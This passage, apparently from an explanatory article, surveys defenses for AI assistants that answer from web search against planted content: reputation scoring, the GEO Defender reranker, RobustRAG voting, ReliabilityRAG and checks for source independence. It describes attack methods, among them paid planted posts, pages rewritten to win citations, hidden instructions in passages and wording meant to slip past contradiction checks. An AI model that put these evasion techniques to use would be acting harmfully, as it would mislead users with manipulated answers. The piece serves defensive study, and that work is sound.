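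An operator could score accounts instead, which would at least separate the doctor from a seller with a new account. But the vendor that sold the Fudan team 13 posts used accounts with an existing history. A wiki page may have hundreds of authors, so the operator would have to score each edit.

Attackers can also exploit a good site's reputation. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This lets a newspaper's latest article rank well immediately, but it may also help a page that a hacker has added to a university's site. Google's spam policies forbid hacked pages and buying an expired domain mainly to benefit from its past reputation, such as using a former elementary school's domain to promote a casino.

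The policies also cover outside material that a site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well. Forums and other sites built for user posts are exempt, so this rule would not apply to a planted Reddit comment, although other spam rules might. In the European Economic Area, Google does not penalize pages under this rule but may rank the part of the site with the outside material separately from the rest. Separate ranking would suit open posting sites better than one score for everything on them.

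### What reputation costs newcomers

A new site has no record, but the filter still has to score it. With Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's numbers, a page from an unknown source must be 2.7 times as similar to the question as a peer-reviewed article to rank equally. Suppose a resident starts a site to report on a flood in their town, and the report has a similarity of 0.95 to a reader's question. Its score is 0.33. A national newspaper's general article about floods, with a similarity of 0.45, scores 0.34 and ranks higher.

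This disadvantage can last. In a version of the filter that adjusted its scores after each question, source types that never reached the top five kept their starting scores. Link-based scores have a similar problem, because people rarely link to a site they have never seen. In *CRED-1*, the median domain with a known registration date was 14 years old, and the youngest was about 11 months old.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) proposes judging a new domain by the articles it publishes, much as professional fact-checkers do. An honest new site could then earn a credibility score sooner, but so could an attacker who publishes accurate articles for a while before adding a false one.

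The strictest reputation filter is a list of approved sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a service can trust the sources on its list, but the list can't cover every question. The open web has material on nearly everything, but the quality is very uneven.

### Judging how a page is written

Another kind of defense examines the page instead of the site. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe GEO Defender, which they built to spot pages rewritten to attract an assistant's citations. It works in two stages. A reranker sorts ten search results and passes the best five to the language model. The team trained this reranker to put an original page, and another relevant honest page, above a rewritten copy of the original.

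The model then reads the five pages together with a set of stored lessons. Each lesson lists warning signs, signs that a page is probably honest, and the conditions in which the lesson applies. It also recommends keeping the page, keeping it only as a backup, or filtering it out. Another AI model wrote the lessons by comparing successes and failures on 36 practice cases. The failures included rewritten pages that the assistant had let through and honest pages that it had wrongly rejected. Because the lessons are part of the prompt, an operator can use them without retraining its main model.

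The test used 100 questions, each with ten real web pages. Seven GEO methods each rewrote one of the ten pages. Twelve questions supplied the practice cases, which included only three of the methods, and the other 88 produced 616 tests. An attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Defense | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of honest pages, relative to answers with no rewritten page |
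|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The filter for unusual text removes pages that a small language model predicts poorly. It flagged 2.4% of the rewritten pages and 4.5% of the honest ones, so it did worse than chance at detecting rewritten pages. The fixed warning was an instruction to prefer claims that other results supported and not to rely on a suspicious page alone. With GPT-5.5, it reduced successful attacks from 45% to 36%, but citations of honest pages fell from 90% to 72%.

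GEO Defender's average gain on honest pages comes mostly from two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which cited more honest pages with it than when no page had been rewritten. On GPT-5.5, citations of honest pages fell slightly, from 89.7% to 86.7%, and an AI judge rated its answers slightly worse. The lessons caused most of this decline. The reranker alone cut successful attacks on GPT-5.5 to 10.1% and kept honest citations at 98.8%. The lessons alone reduced attacks about as much but lowered honest citations to 78%.

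The rewritten pages contained the same facts as the originals, so the results show that GEO Defender resists persuasive presentation, not that it detects false claims. They also don't show how it would treat a clinic's page if the clinic added statistics and references for good reasons. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation use the same techniques and differ only in intent, and a filter has only the text to work with. Every test also included nine other pages, so none resembled a data void.

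### Answering from each passage separately

Corroboration can catch a false claim on a well-written page from a respectable site, provided other pages contradict it. A model that reads all the pages together may not make this comparison, because one planted page can influence how it interprets the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a defense called RobustRAG that prevents this. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for writing answers from retrieved text.) It has three steps:

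1. The system separates the retrieved passages, by default into groups of one.
2. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
3. The system combines the answers, with a limit on how much each can count.

Each passage produces a separate answer, so a planted passage can corrupt only that one. For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote among the answers. For other questions, it extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards those that appear in few answers. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. Another version combines the model's predictions for each successive word.

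Suppose a voter asks whether a county's polls close at 6 pm or 8 pm, and the search returns ten passages. The correct time is 8 pm, but an attacker has planted pages that give 6 pm.

| | Two planted passages | Six planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passages that give 8 pm | 6 | 3 |
| Honest passages that give no time | 2 | 1 |
| Planted passages that give 6 pm | 2 | 6 |
| Result of the vote | 8 pm, by 6 to 2 | 6 pm, by 6 to 3 |

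The attacker wins the second vote without clever wording because the planted passages outnumber the useful legitimate ones. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person relying only on those passages could not reliably find the right answer.

The keyword version is weaker in this example. With the team's default settings for short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know", or in at least three answers, whichever threshold is lower. With two planted passages, eight passages produce an answer, so two mentions are enough. Both "6 pm" and "8 pm" are kept, and the model has to choose between them without the counts. A stricter threshold would remove "6 pm", but it would also remove correct details that appear in only one or two legitimate passages.

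### What RobustRAG guarantees

Let *k* be the number of passages and *k′* the largest number that the attacker can plant. For a vote, the guarantee concerns the *k* − *k′* honest passages that remain:

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > *k′*

If this holds, no set of *k′* planted passages can change the result, whatever they contain and wherever they rank. With two planted passages, the honest vote is 6 to 0, and 6 is more than 2, so the correct answer is certain to win. With six, the honest vote is 3 to 0, and 3 is less than 6, so the correct answer is not guaranteed to win.

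For other kinds of answer, Xiang and colleagues define a response as τ-robust if its quality score is at least τ for every choice of up to *k′* planted passages. On a question with a right and a wrong answer, τ is either 1 or 0. The attacker may know the whole system and write anything in the planted passages. The main version of the guarantee applies only if planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest passages and leave the others unchanged. The model must also always produce the same output from the same input.

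The guarantee applies to one question at a time. Calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so researchers can use it to test a defense, but an assistant can't check it while answering a user.

When one passage in ten was planted, the defense guaranteed that the small model Mistral-7B would correctly answer 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news, compared with the 81% it answered correctly when there was no attack. When the same questions required short written answers, the keyword version of the defense guaranteed 38%. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case, succeeding at most 15% of the time, while some succeeded over 90% of the time without the defense. The guaranteed share fell to zero when half of the passages were planted.

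RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. It also lost detail in longer answers, because keywords are a poor summary of a paragraph. Even with no attack, the keyword version lowered the average score an AI judge gave Mistral-7B's short biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100.

### Choosing the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose which passages to trust. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't conflict. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. Finally, the main model writes its answer from the full text of the passages in that group.

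In the polling example, the six passages that give 8 pm form the largest group when two passages are planted, but the attacker's passages do when six are planted. If the passages were split four to four, the method would use search rank to break the tie, so it combines corroboration with a form of reputation.

Using the full text mostly solves the problem with longer answers. When Shen and colleagues put hidden instructions in the lowest-ranked of ten passages, GPT-4o-mini's score for biographies fell from 81 to 10 without a defense, but only to 79 with ReliabilityRAG. The defense added less than a second per question.

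The study proves two guarantees for this method. The simpler one assumes that the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, that honest passages never contradict one another, and that every planted passage contradicts every honest one. Under these assumptions, if fewer than half of the passages are planted, the chosen group contains all the honest passages and no others.

The other guarantee allows for mistakes by the checker. Let *m* be the number of honest passages, μ a constant between 0 and ½, δ a constant between 0 and 1, and *e* about 2.718. The conditions are:

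- At most one-fifth of the passages are planted.
- The checker reports a false contradiction between two honest answers with a probability below μ ÷ *m*.
- It misses a contradiction between an honest and a planted answer with a probability below ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) ÷ ((1 + δ)*em*).
- Its mistakes on different pairs are independent.
- The total number of passages, *k*, is large enough.

The chosen group then contains no planted passage with probability at least 1 − *e*^(−O(*k*)), so the risk shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

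These conditions are hard to meet together. With 20 passages, four of them planted, and μ set to ¼, the checker must raise false alarms on fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 25% of real contradictions. Adding passages lowers the permitted false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the condition fails once there are ten honest passages, although the proof requires *k* to be large.

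The team's simulations are therefore better evidence for a search that returns ten passages. In them, the checker had a false-alarm rate of 5% and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The risk of including a planted passage stayed near zero until about three of the ten were planted.

An attacker can also word a claim so that it doesn't contradict other pages. A page might say that the polls close at "8 pm or 6 pm", which the checker rarely treats as conflicting with "8 pm". Shen and colleagues tried this against a version of the defense that samples from 50 passages. When the planted passage ranked first, it reached the final group for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the answer that the honest passages supported.

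In practice, many of the ten passages may not support the right answer. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the passages they collected from Google contained the correct answer in the expected words, depending on the set of questions. Some of the others were truncated search snippets or worded the answer differently. But if only three of ten passages support the right answer, four matching planted ones can outvote them. For their tests with several planted passages, the researchers replaced unhelpful passages with reworded copies of useful ones, so those results apply to unusually well-covered subjects.

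### Testing whether sources are independent

Xiang and colleagues expect an attacker to control few passages, because pushing many pages into the top search results is difficult. This is reasonable for well-covered subjects, but in a data void one author can supply every result. For $14, the Fudan team got 13 matching posts online in under half an hour.

Agreement among sources is persuasive only if they could have been wrong independently. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of containing a particular error. If three authors work independently, the chance that all three make it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one person wrote all three pages, the chance is still 10%. A system that requires corroboration therefore has to count independent origins rather than pages.

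The most direct check is for **shared ownership**. The vendor placed the 13 purchased posts on five platforms, so counting each platform once would leave five sources, still enough to pass a rule requiring three. The platforms have different owners, and the common buyer doesn't appear in any of their public records. Ownership checks work better on networks of self-hosted sites, where domain registrations or shared servers may reveal a connection.

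**Copied text** would probably have exposed the purchase, because the posts were nearly identical. Google's spam policies forbid manipulating rankings by republishing other sites' material with slight changes, including translating it automatically or swapping in synonyms. They also forbid creating several sites to hide the scale of mass-produced content. In human reviews under its site reputation policy, Google considers whether near-identical text appears elsewhere. But a language model can write the same claim in 13 different ways, which a simple comparison of wording would miss.

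Honest publishers also reprint other organizations' work. Google exempts wire services and syndicated news from its site reputation policy because newspapers have good reasons to print an agency's report. A corroboration check should still count 50 copies of that report as one source, but it should not treat the newspapers as spam.

**Posting times** provide another clue. Thirteen posts in half an hour look suspicious if they are about an unknown product, but not if they are about an earthquake. An attacker can also spread the posts over a week, though this lengthens the uptake delay. Timing is more useful when combined with other signs, such as shared clients and matching titles, as in the GEOHunter study.

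A system also needs to trace citations back to their origin. The medical paper that cited the bixonimania preprint had different authors, wording and dates, so it would have passed all three checks. An assistant could detect that one source depends on another by checking whether the second contains any evidence of its own. This takes more work than matching text and may require reading a paper's full reference list.

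### A true claim with one source

True information often appears first in a single source. When a researcher posts a preprint or a reporter gets the first interview, nobody else can confirm it for hours or weeks.

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG don't require a second source. Both set aside passages that lead the model to answer "I don't know", so if one passage reports a new result and nine don't mention it, that one passage decides the answer. This helps the seller of the invented supplement Ulvexa as much as it helps the preprint's author. To stop the seller, an operator would have to require a minimum, such as two independent sources, which would also exclude the preprint until someone else confirmed its result.

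Counting how many sources agree can also favor outdated information. Slack's documentation now gives a limit of 201 rows for a table, up from 101. If a search returned that page and nine older blog posts that give the old limit, a vote would favor 101 by nine to one. Testing the sources for independence would not help, because the blog posts may be independent and were correct when published.

Reputation can sometimes replace corroboration if an assistant judges it separately for each type of claim. Slack is the best source on Slack's limits, and a regulator is the best source on its own recall notices, so an assistant could accept those claims from them without corroboration. This exception has to be narrow, because a source can be reliable on one claim and not another. For example, Ulvexa's seller is a good source on the product's price but not on its safety for infants.

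The assistant can refuse to repeat other claims that have only one source, or present them with a warning. A refusal might say only that no confirmed information is available. A warning might read, "One preprint, posted yesterday, reports this result. No independent source has confirmed it." The warning meets the corroboration requirement because the assistant reports who made the claim without stating it as fact.

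Suppose 100 such claims reach an assistant, and 80 are true. Refusing to repeat them blocks the 20 false claims but also withholds the 80 true ones. A warning lets all 100 through and relies on readers to treat them with caution. Refusal is therefore better where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as a claim about a drug's safety for a child, and a warning is better for claims about the color of an aircraft or an early scientific result. An operator can't leave this choice to the model, because only about a quarter of the answers that cited or used a test page in the Abu Dhabi study expressed any doubt.

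### Rules against manipulation, and the case for GEO

On May 15, 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies to include attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* shows that the earlier wording mentioned only deceiving users and manipulating rankings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes Google's stated reason for the change, which was to make clear that the policies cover all of Google Search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) says the update applies existing rules and adds no new ones.

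Google detects violations with automated systems and, when necessary, human reviewers. It may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. The policy doesn't include figures on how often Google has penalized sites for manipulating AI answers, so it is weak evidence that such manipulation has become riskier. In the GEOHunter tests that October, Google's AI Overviews said that commercial promotion was behind claims that a bicycle maker was the best, but the model may have detected the promotion even if Google took no action against the sites.

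The measures that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have published mostly address other dangers, such as prompt injection and the theft of private data. An assistant with all of these measures in place could still repeat a false claim that is politely worded and well formatted.

Companies that sell GEO present it as a successor to search engine optimization. Honest GEO is defensible because it makes an assistant's answers more accurate, as when a shop states its prices clearly or a hospital puts its visiting hours at the top of a page. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, agree that GEO for a merchant's products is "not inherently harmful", but they criticize influence that users can't see. According to their analysis of company websites and blogs, GEO firms generate many posts about a client and distribute them across outside platforms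 that assistants often cite, such as Reddit.

Those posts can look like independent support for the client. A conventional results page labels its paid placements, but an assistant that recommends an office chair based on five paid posts may show them as ordinary links. Wen and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of commercial influence in the answer itself, and for outside audits of how much paid material affects recommendations. Disclosure would also help a corroboration check, because the system could count all the posts one client paid for as a single source. It would not expose sellers who hide their payments, who have the most to gain from appearing independent.
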